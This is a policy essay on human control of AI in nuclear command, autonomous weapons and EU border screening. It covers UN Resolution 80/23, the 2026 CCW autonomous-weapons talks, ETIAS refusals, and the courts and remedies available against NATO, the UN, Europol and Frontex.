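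The resolution also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that their systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It does not provide for inspections, and Mexico told the other delegations that the resolution set up no new mechanism or process.

### The launch decision and the warning before it

The resolution quotes pledges that four nuclear powers had already made. In November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". France and the United Kingdom made a broader pledge, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions".

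Suppose a satellite detects several bright heat sources in another country. One program classifies them as missiles, and a second recommends firing back before they land. The president has ten minutes, sees no reason to doubt the warning and gives the order. The table shows which parts of this process each text would cover.

| Step | US–China pledge | French–British pledge | Resolution 80/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
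| Software classifies the heat sources as missiles | No | Yes, if critical to the decision | Yes |
| Software recommends a response | No | Yes, if critical to the decision | Yes |
| The president decides | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Software passes the order to the forces | No | Yes, if critical to carrying it out | Yes |

The president's decision would satisfy the US–China pledge even if the heat came from forest fires. The president would then be much like the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who made their own decision but relied on an incorrect symbol on a screen.

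Warning software also has few real attacks to learn from. RSIS points out that the software may therefore do well in simulations but fail in use, and that an enemy could tamper with its training data to make it ignore certain threats.

Nobody could read the raw satellite data in ten minutes, so human control over the warning has to leave some of the work to machines. It could mean that analysts see the data behind the classification, compare it with data from a different kind of sensor, and can tell the president if they doubt the classification. The resolution doesn't define control or oversight, so it doesn't specifically require any of these steps. The French–British pledge is also vague, because each government decides for itself which actions are "critical".

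### Why no nuclear power voted for it

The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the opponents. Six have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The others were Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The remaining nuclear powers, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, so no nuclear-armed state supported the resolution.

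RSIS summarises their reasons. Russia thought the Assembly's discussion of the subject was premature because the nuclear powers had not yet discussed it among themselves. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted the text to cover a wider range of risks and to recognise that nuclear states run their systems differently and disclose different amounts about them.

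The complaint about benefits is accurate, since the resolution mentions them only in connection with disarmament. But it doesn't forbid other uses of AI that might be beneficial, such as helping analysts to recognise a false alarm. It demands human control, which France and Britain say they already maintain, so the omission of other benefits seems a weak reason for them to vote against it.

RSIS suggests that the nuclear powers did not want even a non-binding text to create expectations about their conduct. They probably also objected to the request to publish policies, since explaining exactly how officers check a warning may help an enemy to deceive them. A short pledge reveals much less, and the government that makes it can decide what it means.

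France and Britain did not oppose UN discussion of military AI in general. Neither country voted against or abstained on a broader resolution that the Assembly passed by 167 votes to 5 on the same day. The United States opposed both resolutions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the US warning that the broader text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology".

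Resolution 80/23 also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for autumn 2026. States with and without nuclear weapons were still divided that December, when the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons held a conference and called for the weapons to stay under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the nuclear powers did not attend.

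### What the autonomous weapons text would ban

The talks on conventional weapons concern lethal autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 member states and a separate protocol for each type of weapon it regulates.

A group of government experts spent 30 days in formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on the "elements" of a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. France interpreted the result as creating two categories, with some systems prohibited and the rest regulated, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week.

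The fullest public account of how this would work is the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war. The paper describes the draft of July 2026, which the experts later weakened. That draft banned using an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be anticipated and limited as the laws of war require. For other systems, it required human judgement and control, realistic testing, and functions that were predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

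The bans closely follow existing law. An earlier version from December 2025, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), prohibited attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons, which are already illegal with any weapon. It also barred states from making or acquiring systems that cannot be used lawfully, although they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. In practice, the state that wants the weapon would usually judge whether it can be used lawfully.

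The ICRC supported the July draft as a basis for negotiations but wanted two additions that go beyond existing law:

- A ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or that are designed to target people.
- A limit on other autonomous weapons, which could attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships.

The first would protect soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC doubts that a machine could reliably recognise a soldier who is wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces, criminals or terrorists would acquire such weapons. To support the second, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a day. The bus may be a lawful target while the soldiers are on board, but a machine could attack it after it returns to carrying civilians.

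Under these additions, machines in NATO's planned automated zone on its eastern border could still fire by themselves at drones and tanks, but a person would have to choose any target consisting of soldiers on foot. The additions would not have protected the British Tornado, because a combat aircraft is military by nature.

### Does control have to be direct?

Campaigners and the ICRC call for "meaningful human control". The experts' drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves more room for different arrangements. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* reports that the November 2024 version prohibited the use of any system that operated without such judgement and control. The July 2026 draft still required human control but moved this requirement out of the list of prohibitions.

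The main disagreement is about when a person must exercise control. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, asked governments whether the law always requires direct control while a weapon selects and attacks a target. Under the alternative, indirect control, a person sets limits before the weapon starts looking for a target. Italy said the text adopted in September recognises both.

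Indirect control can be strong or almost empty, depending on the limits. Suppose a drone searches for missile launchers and attacks any vehicle that it classifies as one. In this region, it would mistake one civilian lorry per 100 square kilometres per day for a launcher. If *r* is that rate, *A* the area searched and *t* the time in days, the expected number of lorries it attacks is:

$$N = r \times A \times t$$

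If an officer sends the drone to search 10 square kilometres for half an hour, *N* is about 0.002, or one lorry in roughly 500 missions. If the officer lets it search 400 square kilometres for a whole day, with enough ammunition, *N* is 4. The software is the same and an officer approves both missions, but the officer can hardly know what the drone will meet on the second.

Supporters of a flexible standard have a good case in missile defence, where asking for approval at the last moment might leave no time to fire. But a government could use the same standard to defend the day-long search. A treaty could reduce this risk by setting maximum areas and times for each type of target, with generous limits for incoming missiles and very tight ones for vehicles near a town.

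Governments also disagree about the purpose of human control. Russia and the United States treat it mainly as a way to comply with the laws of war. On that view, the case for control would weaken if machines became better than soldiers at telling military targets from civilian ones. Russia already argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm. Other governments want limits that would apply even to accurate machines, and Panama regretted that the September text left out ethical considerations.

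### The case for and against a treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol. Jurist, a legal news service, reported that they had broad support, citing a campaign group's count of 98 states that favoured a binding agreement or were open to one. Most governments at the conference argued that existing law was not written for machines that choose targets. Austria added that without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. NATO's conflicting thresholds for automated fire show that this can happen even among allies.

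Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on autonomous weapons, because the laws of war already apply to them. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. An international standard would then do little to restrict states, since each could define control to fit the weapons it had already built.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. It praised the September text for explaining human control, but said experts still had to work out how existing law applies and when states should review a modified weapon. It proposed specialised subgroups, a mandate of several years and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Some of this is reasonable, because a rule on testing needs technical detail and a learning system may change after its legal review. But negotiators could work out such details while drafting a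 treaty, so the need for expertise doesn't by itself justify delaying one.

Some governments took positions in between. India wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology. France said it could support negotiations but would accept another mandate if that was the only way to reach consensus. Switzerland wanted a binding agreement, possibly combined with political commitments.

The ICRC wanted negotiations in 2027, before the weapons spread too widely to control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for binding rules, but In den Bosch said in March that governments would miss it, as ThePrint reported.

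### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the September text. Most of the bargaining took place behind closed doors. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the most detailed account, partly based on what delegates reportedly said in the corridors. He works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. In his telling, the proposal changed as follows:

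1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the main terms were in square brackets, which mark wording that delegates still dispute. Alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate", and "instrument" for "protocol".
3. On Friday, the proposal became a "framework protocol", then a plain protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.
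4. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the text proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist reports that states postponed the choice between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished.

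The result is weaker than most governments wanted, but it goes further than the previous mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that it could also be viewed pessimistically. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

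The consensus rule gave the two sides unequal bargaining positions. Russia and the United States could accept a failed conference, because without an agreement they would face no new rules. The treaty's supporters risked losing the expert group, whose mandate was running out, so they had more reason to give way, even though they outnumbered the other side. The same thing had happened in September, when Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

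This use of consensus is harder to defend than NATO's. Each NATO member has a strong claim to a veto because a NATO decision commits the whole alliance, whereas a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia could have let the others negotiate a protocol without joining it. It may have feared that a protocol would stigmatise its weapons even if it stayed out, or that courts and other governments would come to treat the rules as a general standard.

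An important advantage of consensus is that it keeps the countries building the weapons in the talks. For this reason, South Africa warned against moving the talks elsewhere, although it wanted a treaty. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines outside the CCW, and Russia and the United States never joined the ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to restrain the largest armed forces.

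A treaty could still influence the allies of states that refuse to join. If Belgium joined, for example, its forces might have to follow stricter rules than American forces in the same NATO operation. Supporters could also use the General Assembly, where 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2025 and six opposed it. But the resolution only called for further work towards possible negotiations, and some governments that voted for it might refuse to sign a ban. Poland and Türkiye, both NATO members, abstained.

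The treaty's supporters could set their own deadline. If the group has no text with clear limits on autonomous weapons by the end of 2027, they could begin negotiations elsewhere and invite the others to join later. That would give Russia and the United States a reason to compromise, because blocking agreement in the CCW would no longer stop other states from writing the rules.

### How could anyone check?

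Even a binding rule would be hard to verify. A nuclear explosion sends out waves that stations on other continents can record, but human control leaves no comparable trace. From a distance, a drone that waited for an officer's approval looks the same as one that didn't. A software update could also remove the approval step the day after an inspection.

Inspectors would need records from inside the weapon system. A useful log would record what the software detected, what the officer saw, when the officer approved the attack and which version of the software was running. The July draft's traceability requirement is a step towards such records, but a requirement to keep records does not give foreign inspectors the right to read them.

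Armed forces would be reluctant to hand over such logs, because they reveal how the weapons find their targets. Each state could instead give a neutral body a digital fingerprint of every log soon after an operation. The state would keep the log itself and open it only if someone alleged an unlawful attack. Inspectors could then check whether the state had changed the log after submitting the fingerprint, but not whether the log was originally accurate or complete.

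An accurate log could still show that officers exercised very little judgement. An officer who approved 40 targets in 40 seconds was formally in control of each attack but can't have examined the targets. Inspectors could check how long officers spent on each target and how often they refused one. They could also ask for an exercise in which some of the proposed targets are deliberately wrong, to test whether officers use their power to refuse.

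The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people might be easier to check in some cases. Investigators could examine a captured drone for software that recognises human figures. If the drone had no radio or cable link, nobody could have approved its target after launch. These checks would not work for every weapon, because some drones would be destroyed and the software might recognise people in order to avoid hitting them.

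Nuclear command systems would be the hardest to inspect, because governments keep them isolated and secret to protect them from attack. In Resolution 80/23, the General Assembly asks nuclear powers only to inform other states voluntarily, and "without prejudice to national security". Two rivals could still learn about each other's procedures by exchanging descriptions of how their officers confirm a warning, or by holding a joint exercise with a simulated false alarm. Neither measure would prove that people remain in control during routine operations, but officers who have seen how the other side handles a false alarm may more readily believe that a real false alarm is a mistake.

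## Who answers when automated analysis is wrong

Rules on human control settle who must take a decision, but not who must explain and repair a wrong one. When several organisations each supply part of the analysis, each can truthfully say that it did not decide alone. This leaves an accountability gap if the person harmed cannot make any of them explain, correct or pay for the harm.

ETIAS, the EU's planned system for screening visa-free travellers, is a good place to look for such gaps because its rules give outsiders more rights than those of NATO or the UN. ETIAS has not started, so the following case is invented.

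### One refusal with several authors

Suppose the electrician in São Paulo applies to travel to Lisbon for the holiday, and software that eu-LISA runs finds two matches. One is with a risk indicator that Frontex staff wrote for people under 30 in the building trades who live in certain cities. The other is with a phone number that Europol put on the watchlist because a smuggler used it two years ago, and which the phone company has since given to the electrician. A Portuguese officer asks Europol for an opinion, receives a negative one and refuses the application because of a security risk.

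Perhaps nobody broke a rule. Europol has to review its watchlist entries at least once a year, so a number can be out of date for months before the next review. The officer may overrule Europol but must justify this in the file, so agreeing is easier. If another member state had supplied the data and objected, Portugal would have had to refuse, and its officer would not have needed to record reasons.

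The table shows where the electrician could complain. It combines the data protection chapter of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) with Karaiskou and Vavoula's account of the remedies.

| What was wrong | Who answers for it | Where the complaint goes |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal | Portugal's ETIAS National Unit | An appeal in Portugal, under Portuguese law |
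| Data in the application file | The National Unit or Frontex's Central Unit | Either unit, which must reply within 30 days |
| Frontex's use of personal data in the indicator | Frontex | The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), then the EU courts |
| The watchlist entry | Europol | Europol or the EDPS, then the EU courts |
| A software fault | eu-LISA | A claim for compensation in the EU courts |

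The electrician has to know what went wrong to choose the right place. Winning in one place may also change nothing in another. A Portuguese court could cancel the refusal because the officer's reasoning was inadequate, but Frontex's indicator would stay in use for the next applicant, because only the Court of Justice can declare an EU measure invalid.

In a 2020 case about visas, the Court of Justice held that judges in the refusing country cannot review the merits of another country's objection. If the same rule applied to ETIAS and Spain had objected, the electrician might need a lawyer in Madrid to challenge the objection in court, as well as one in Lisbon to challenge the refusal.

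Few people would do this for a holiday. Correcting the data and paying €20 for a new application would be quicker, since an earlier refusal does not automatically lead to another. An officer who approves the new application can add a flag to show that the hit was false. But reapplying works only if the electrician knows that the phone number was the problem, and it gives no court a chance to examine the indicator.

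Experience with the EU's visa database suggests that complaints will be rare. Karaiskou and Vavoula report that people made only a few dozen requests to see their data between September 2011 and December 2015. ETIAS may do better because applicants can write directly to its Central Unit, whichever country they plan to visit. Karaiskou and Vavoula fear, however, that the Central Unit will forward requests to the national units without considering them.

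### What the refusal may leave out

The officer chooses the grounds for refusal from a standard list. Some grounds are precise, such as a stolen passport, but "security risk" is vague. The officer must also fill in a box with facts and reasoning. Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome the box but doubt that it will always give an applicant enough information to disprove the officer's assumptions. The screening rules are secret, and the applicant may never learn that profiling played a part.

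The Court of Justice has set some minimum standards. In the 2020 visa case, it required authorities to give the essence of their reasons as well as the standard ground. In the passenger data case, it held that people must be able to understand how the criteria and software work, so that they can decide whether to sue. Authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If the person sues, the judges must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. The person must be able to examine them too, unless this would put state security at risk.

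Karaiskou and Vavoula want this exception to stay narrow for ETIAS, because the EU adopted it mainly as border law. Secrecy might then be justified for an indicator about terrorism, but not for every indicator that someone links to public security.

Scholars differ on how much a refusal should reveal when it follows a match with an indicator. Karaiskou and Vavoula think officers can explain the match in plain language without disclosing the indicator. Csatlós (2024), in *Prospective implementation of ai for enhancing European (in)security*, argues that giving proper reasons would mean revealing data linked to the profiling, because a general description of the system cannot explain a particular decision. Csatlós seems right, because an indicator combines only a few traits, such as age, job and city, and any honest explanation would reveal most of them.

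A better solution would be to stop refusals from depending on the indicator. Officers must already assess each applicant individually, but Karaiskou and Vavoula point out that the regulation does not require that assessment to include factual elements. If the regulation required at least one fact about the applicant's own conduct, the refusal could state that fact and leave the indicator secret. An officer who found no such fact would have to approve the application.

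The watchlist hit is harder, because revealing it would warn a real smuggler to change phones. The officer could instead ask how long the applicant has had the number. The regulation lets officers request more information and gives applicants ten days to reply, but officers must choose their requests from the Commission's list. That list should include questions that an innocent person can easily answer.

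### The approval that nobody signed

If the software instead finds no hit and approves someone who later attacks a market in Lisbon, the file will show that the central system issued the authorisation. It will contain no officer's reasons, because no officer reviewed the application.

The victims could claim compensation from a member state or eu-LISA if either had acted incompatibly with the regulation. They would have an argument if a software fault had stopped the system from checking a database, but probably not if everything had worked and the attacker had matched no indicator. The regulation's compensation rule does not name Frontex, although Frontex remains liable under more general EU law. Any defendant could also argue that an authorisation gives no right of entry, and that a border guard let the attacker in.

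A refused applicant has a reason to complain at once, but nobody appeals against an approval, so a wrong approval may come to light only after someone has been harmed. The public is likely to blame officials more for one attack than for a thousand cancelled holidays, which gives those who write the indicators a reason to make them too broad.

An official could sign off on the software's settings instead of on each approval. When authorising a change to the indicators, the official would record how many dangerous people the software would then be likely to miss and how many harmless people it would be likely to flag. After an attack, investigators could ask whether that judgement had been reasonable at the time.

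### Whose act was it?

International law has rules for deciding whose act something was. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed draft articles on the responsibility of international organisations in 2011. Courts and governments use them as a guide, although they are not a treaty.

Under Article 6, an organisation is responsible for what its organs and agents do in carrying out their functions. Article 7 covers organs that a state lends to an organisation, such as a battalion of peacekeepers. Their conduct counts as the organisation's if the organisation has "effective control" over it. Under Article 48, an organisation and a state can both be responsible for the same wrongful act.

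The articles have no separate category for software, so its output has to count as the conduct of the people who chose it, set it up or acted on it. In the electrician's case, the conduct of Frontex and Europol counts as the EU's because both are EU agencies, while the refusal is Portugal's act.

Military cases are less clear. Suppose NATO staff set Maven to list every vehicle to which it assigns at least a 70% probability of being a missile launcher, and an allied pilot bombs a bus on that list. Setting the threshold was NATO's act because its own staff chose it. The bombing was also NATO's act if NATO had effective control over it. But governments restrict how NATO can use their aircraft, and a government that could have stopped the mission will find it hard to deny all responsibility.

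Courts have used different tests of control. In 2007 the European Court of Human Rights asked who had "ultimate authority and control" over NATO-led troops in Kosovo, and attributed their conduct to the UN. In 2013 the Dutch Supreme Court asked who controlled Dutch peacekeepers at Srebrenica in practice. It found the Netherlands responsible for the deaths of three men whom the peacekeepers had made leave the Dutch compound.

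The Dutch approach suits automated analysis better because it focuses on the people who could have changed the outcome. For the bus, these include the officer who chose the 70% threshold, perhaps months earlier. It is fairly easy to attribute that choice to NATO but much harder to prove that it was unlawful and caused the deaths, partly because a reasonable threshold can still produce a terrible mistake. The draft articles also set out only how states and organisations can invoke responsibility, so the families would still need a court willing to hear their case.

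### Claiming from Europol without knowing who was at fault

EU courts have recently made it easier to bring claims against EU agencies. One important case arose from the investigation into the murder of the journalist Ján Kuciak and his fiancée, Martina Kušnírová. In 2018, Slovak authorities asked Europol to secure and transfer data from two phones, which they suspected belonged to the businessman Marián Kočner (Riehle, 2024, *Court of Justice Establishes Joint and Several Liability*). Private messages later appeared in the press.

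Kočner claimed €100,000 from Europol, partly for the leak and partly for "mafia lists" that he said had included his name. In 2021 the EU's General Court dismissed the claim. It found no proof that Europol's conduct was linked to the leak or that Europol had drawn up the lists.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Europol and the member state concerned are jointly and severally liable for such harm, so a victim can claim the full amount from either. The victim must prove that unlawful data processing during cooperation between Europol and the member state caused damage, but not which of them was at fault. Kočner received €2,000 for the leak and nothing for the lists.

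Europol and the member state can decide later how to divide the compensation between them, which spares the victim an argument that only insiders could win. According to *Is Europol's Joint and Several Liability Regime Transforming Responsibility*, Europol's Management Board decides any dispute over the division by a two-thirds majority. But the board consists mainly of member states' representatives, and the public may never learn who made the mistake.

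This ruling might help the electrician if Europol and Portugal had processed the phone number unlawfully, but not if Europol had a lawful reason to list the number and was wrong. It also rests on rules specific to Europol, so it does not automatically cover a Frontex indicator. Under the ETIAS rules, a member state or eu-LISA can avoid liability by proving that it was not responsible for the event that caused the damage, so Portugal could still try to blame Frontex.

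### What changed for Frontex

Two judgments of 18 December 2025 weakened that kind of defence. Both cases involved an EU agency that had worked alongside a national authority, though neither concerned automated analysis.

Alaa Hamoudi, a Syrian, said he landed on the Greek island of Samos in April 2020 with 21 others to seek asylum. He said police took their phones and forced them back to sea while a Frontex surveillance plane flew overhead. The General Court dismissed his claim because he could not prove conclusively that he had been there. It did not act on his request that Frontex hand over documents.

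According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Action for damages brought against Frontex in a case of pushback* (2025), the higher court disagreed because requiring conclusive proof from people in that position could give Frontex "de facto immunity". A claimant needs only prima facie evidence, meaning evidence detailed and consistent enough to justify an investigation. Hamoudi's statement and a press article met this standard, so the General Court should have obtained the relevant information from Frontex.

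The other claimants were a Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children, who reached the Greek island of Milos in October 2016 and asked for asylum. Days later, Greece and Frontex flew them to Türkiye. The General Court held that Frontex could not be liable because it had no power to assess asylum claims or the merits of return decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Joint return operations* (2025) reports that the higher court rejected this reasoning and held that Frontex had to check that a written return decision existed for each passenger. Frontex could also be liable alongside Greece for breaches of rights during the flight.

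Both rulings could help people refused an ETIAS travel authorisation. An applicant can no more easily produce an agency's internal records than Hamoudi could, so a court might accept a plausible account and order Frontex to produce the records. Frontex also could not escape every claim by saying that a national officer took the final decision, because the regulation requires Frontex itself to check hits and to assess indicators before and after using them. But these are arguments by analogy, and a judge could decide that a cancelled holiday is too different from a forced return at sea for the same reasoning to apply.

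Opinions differ on how far the rulings go. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) calls them a turning point, because a claim for damages is in practice the only judicial remedy against Frontex. *On Frontex’s Operational Powers, Allocation of Responsibility for Fundamental Rights Violations* (Carlier and Frasca, 2026) reads them alongside a European Court of Human Rights decision that declared a case against Italy inadmissible, and describes accountability in EU migration control as still fragmented. *Addressing the Accountability Gap?* (Lourenço, 2026) notes earlier criticism that the EU courts had "shielded" Frontex.

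The caution is justified, because the Court of Justice awarded no compensation and sent both cases back to the General Court. The Kosovo families won the right to a hearing in 2024, but such a victory may bring little. According to IEU Monitoring (2024), a review panel had already found that the EU mission breached their rights, and the head of the mission carried out only some of the panel's recommendations. The General Court dismissed the claim for damages on 26 September 2025, according to International Democracy Watch's *EU*.

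### No comparable court for NATO or the UN

People harmed by NATO or the UN have no equivalent of the EU courts. Both organisations have tribunals for their own staff, but a villager whose house either organisation destroys cannot bring a case there. National courts usually cannot hear a case against either organisation, because treaties give both immunity from legal process.

Immunity prevents a court in one member state from punishing the UN for a decision that the state disliked, or from tying up a peace operation in lawsuits. The 1946 convention on the UN's immunity also requires the organisation to provide other ways of settling private disputes, but in practice the UN largely decides which claims qualify.

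Victims of the cholera epidemic in Haiti never had a hearing on whether the UN owed them compensation. Peacekeepers brought the disease to the country in 2010, and it killed about 10,000 people. The UN said in 2013 that it could not receive the victims' claims, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The UN later apologised and promised a voluntary aid programme.

Peace operations have claims procedures for ordinary accidents, but the General Assembly has capped compensation for death or injury at $50,000. The UN also rejects liability for damage it considers operationally necessary. Suppose a mission moved a patrol because software forecast violence elsewhere, and gunmen then attacked the village the patrol had left. The villagers would struggle even to frame a claim, since the UN could say that commanders always have to choose whom to protect.

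NATO members offer a better way to claim compensation for damage on their own territory. Under a 1951 agreement, if a Dutch pilot on duty in Poland damages a farm, the owner can claim from Poland. The Netherlands then normally pays 75% of the cost. Like the Kočner ruling, this spares the victim from working out which government to sue. Someone whom NATO bombs outside its members' territory can't use this process and has to try the courts of the country that supplied the aircraft. Those courts may refuse to judge military decisions, and the evidence may belong to a different ally.

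### What the AI Act does not cover

The EU's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, will not fill these gaps. It excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. NATO's use of Maven for targeting is therefore outside the Act. The Act could apply if an EU country used similar software to coordinate flood relief.

The Act covers AI used in border screening. It treats AI that assesses the risk a traveller poses as high-risk, so such systems must meet stricter requirements. People significantly affected by such a system can ask for a clear explanation of its role in the decision. Karaiskou and Vavoula add that people will be able to complain to the authority that supervises AI products. But ETIAS screening rules that staff write without machine learning may not count as AI.

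The long transition for EU border databases may matter less than it first seemed, because it covers only AI in service before 2 August 2027. If ETIAS launches after that date, any AI in it would not have until the end of 2030 to comply. That would give the agencies a reason to launch before the cut-off, even if the software needed more testing.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act to postpone the requirements for this class of high-risk system from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, which could also delay protection. The proposal would not have extended the Act to military or national security systems.

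### Four different gaps

People use "accountability gap" for problems that need different solutions:

- There is no author when nobody, or nobody the victim can identify, made the decision that caused the harm.
- There are no reasons when someone decided but will not explain why.
- There is no forum when no independent body can hear the complaint.
- There is no remedy when a body hears the complaint but cannot or will not put things right.

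| Case | Author | Reasons | Forum | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrician's refusal | An officer relying on two agencies | Probably incomplete | Portuguese and EU courts | A new decision, perhaps damages |
| Wrong automatic approval | Nobody for the individual case | None | Courts, if someone broke a rule | Unlikely |
| Kočner | Europol or Slovakia | Not needed to win | EU courts | €2,000 |
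| Kosovo families | An EU mission | A panel's findings | EU courts, after an appeal | None from the General Court |
| NATO strike outside the alliance | NATO, the pilot's country or both | Mostly secret | Perhaps a national court | Often only voluntary payments |
| Flawed UN patrol forecast | UN staff | At the UN's discretion | The UN's own procedure | Limited or none |

Automation is most directly responsible for decisions that have no human author, since software can approve a traveller with no official involved. An opaque model can also make decisions harder to explain. The lack of a forum for complaints against NATO and the UN predates automation and comes from their immunity, so a bombing victim would still have no court if human analysts replaced Maven.

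### Testing the proposed fixes

Logs help only if the right people can use them. eu-LISA must record the data used in each automated check, any hits, the result of the identity check and the staff member who carried out that check. Data protection authorities can ask to see these logs, but the regulation allows the logs to be used only to check that the processing was permissible and for data security. Someone appealing a decision cannot simply demand them.

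The logs may also omit the most useful fact, which version of a risk indicator was running, because the regulation does not expressly require a record of it. A later amendment, quoted by EU Monitor, provides for keeping the reference number of the database record that triggered a hit. The EU could also give each indicator a number and print it on the refusal. Applicants would not learn what the number meant, but a judge could look it up, and a rights group that saw the same number on hundreds of refusals could challenge the indicator itself.

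Naming the reviewer identifies someone to hold responsible, but perhaps the wrong person. The ETIAS officer had a few days to decide, a negative opinion from Europol and no way of knowing that the number had passed to someone else. Blaming the officer alone would be a mistake. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown avoided the same mistake by looking beyond the Patriot crew to the people who set the classification criteria.

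Those who configure a system should therefore answer for it as well. For every important setting, the organisation could record who approved it, what errors they expected and when they must review it. In ETIAS this would cover Frontex's indicators and the Commission's rule on how closely a name must match. The organisation must answer for these officials anyway, so it need not publish their names, but an investigator should be able to question them.

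Extending joint liability from Europol to everyone involved in an ETIAS decision would stop Portugal and Frontex from referring the electrician to each other. It is the best of these fixes for someone who already has a case. It would do little to improve the software, because few people will sue over a holiday and awards may be as small as Kočner's. Agencies might also share less data if they feared paying for one another's mistakes. The EU could limit that risk by making the body at fault repay the others and publishing the reason.

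Outside audits can find patterns that no single applicant would notice. The EDPS must have the ETIAS Central Unit and eu-LISA audited at least every three years, with full access to their documents and logs. The European Parliament receives a report. But the Commission must review the risks behind the indicators at least every six months, so Frontex could revise an indicator six times between audits. Auditors should examine new indicators soon after they take effect, and check a sample of automatic approvals as well as refusals.

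A British case shows why it matters that people can challenge the tool itself. Karaiskou and Vavoula describe software that rated visa applicants green, amber or red. The government withdrew it in 2020 after campaigners took legal action over discrimination. Appeals against individual refusals might have corrected some decisions while leaving the software in use.

None of these fixes would give people harmed by NATO or the UN a forum for their complaints. A partial model is the independent ombudsperson who, since 2009, has reviewed requests to leave the UN's list of people linked to al-Qaida. A recommendation to remove someone now takes effect unless the Security Council's members all agree to reject it or the Council itself decides otherwise. NATO could appoint a similar reviewer, with security clearance, to examine Maven's records after a strike and recommend compensation. Governments would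 resist showing their intelligence to an outsider, but they could choose the reviewer together and keep the evidence secret.

### Was human intelligence any easier to challenge?

Defenders of automated analysis can reply that people harmed by mistakes were no better off before it. The UN put Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its al-Qaida list in 2001, and the EU froze his assets without showing him the evidence. No algorithm was involved. He won in the EU courts in 2008 and again in 2013. The UN had removed him from its list before the second ruling, after a review by its ombudsperson.

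The 2009 bombing of two fuel tankers near Kunduz, Afghanistan, is an even stronger example of how victims can be left without a legal remedy even when everyone knows who gave the order. A German colonel in the NATO-led force ordered the strike after an informant said that only insurgents were present. It killed dozens of civilians. German prosecutors dropped their investigation of the colonel, German courts refused the families compensation, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found that Germany had investigated adequately. The families received only voluntary payments.

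Secrecy and immunity limited accountability for human analysis before AI, but that is a poor reason to accept the same limits for software, because one faulty setting can affect thousands of people before anyone notices. An informant's mistake about Kunduz led to one strike, whereas a mistake in an ETIAS indicator would be repeated for every applicant who matched it.

Software could make errors easier to investigate. An expert can rerun a program with the original data and change one setting to see how the result differs, whereas a judge cannot recreate the conditions in which an informant observed something. The expert can do this only if the organisation has kept the data, settings and program version it used.

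## Arguments over which decisions must stay human

Some people think that certain decisions should never go to software, even if good records would help investigators find out why it went wrong. Others think that people already keep too many decisions they make badly. Most proposals for dividing decisions between people and software rely on one or more of five criteria: whether anyone can undo the act, whether anyone can check the output against known results, how much time there is, whether the question is one of fact or of value, and whether the organisation owes those affected a reason from a person.

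### Can anyone undo the act?

An organisation can let software make a decision if it can correct any mistake later. If a program wrongly blocks a bank transfer, an official can release the money the next day, but if it shoots down an airliner, nobody can undo the deaths. On this view, software could block transfers by itself, but a person would have to approve shooting down an aircraft.

Missile defence is a difficult case for the irreversibility criterion because holding fire can also cause irreversible harm, for example if an officer hesitates and a missile hits a town. The criterion still helps if it is applied to both options. Firing at debris mistaken for a ballistic missile wastes an interceptor, whereas firing at an airliner kills everyone on board. Irreversibility is therefore a further reason to require human approval before firing at anything that might carry people.

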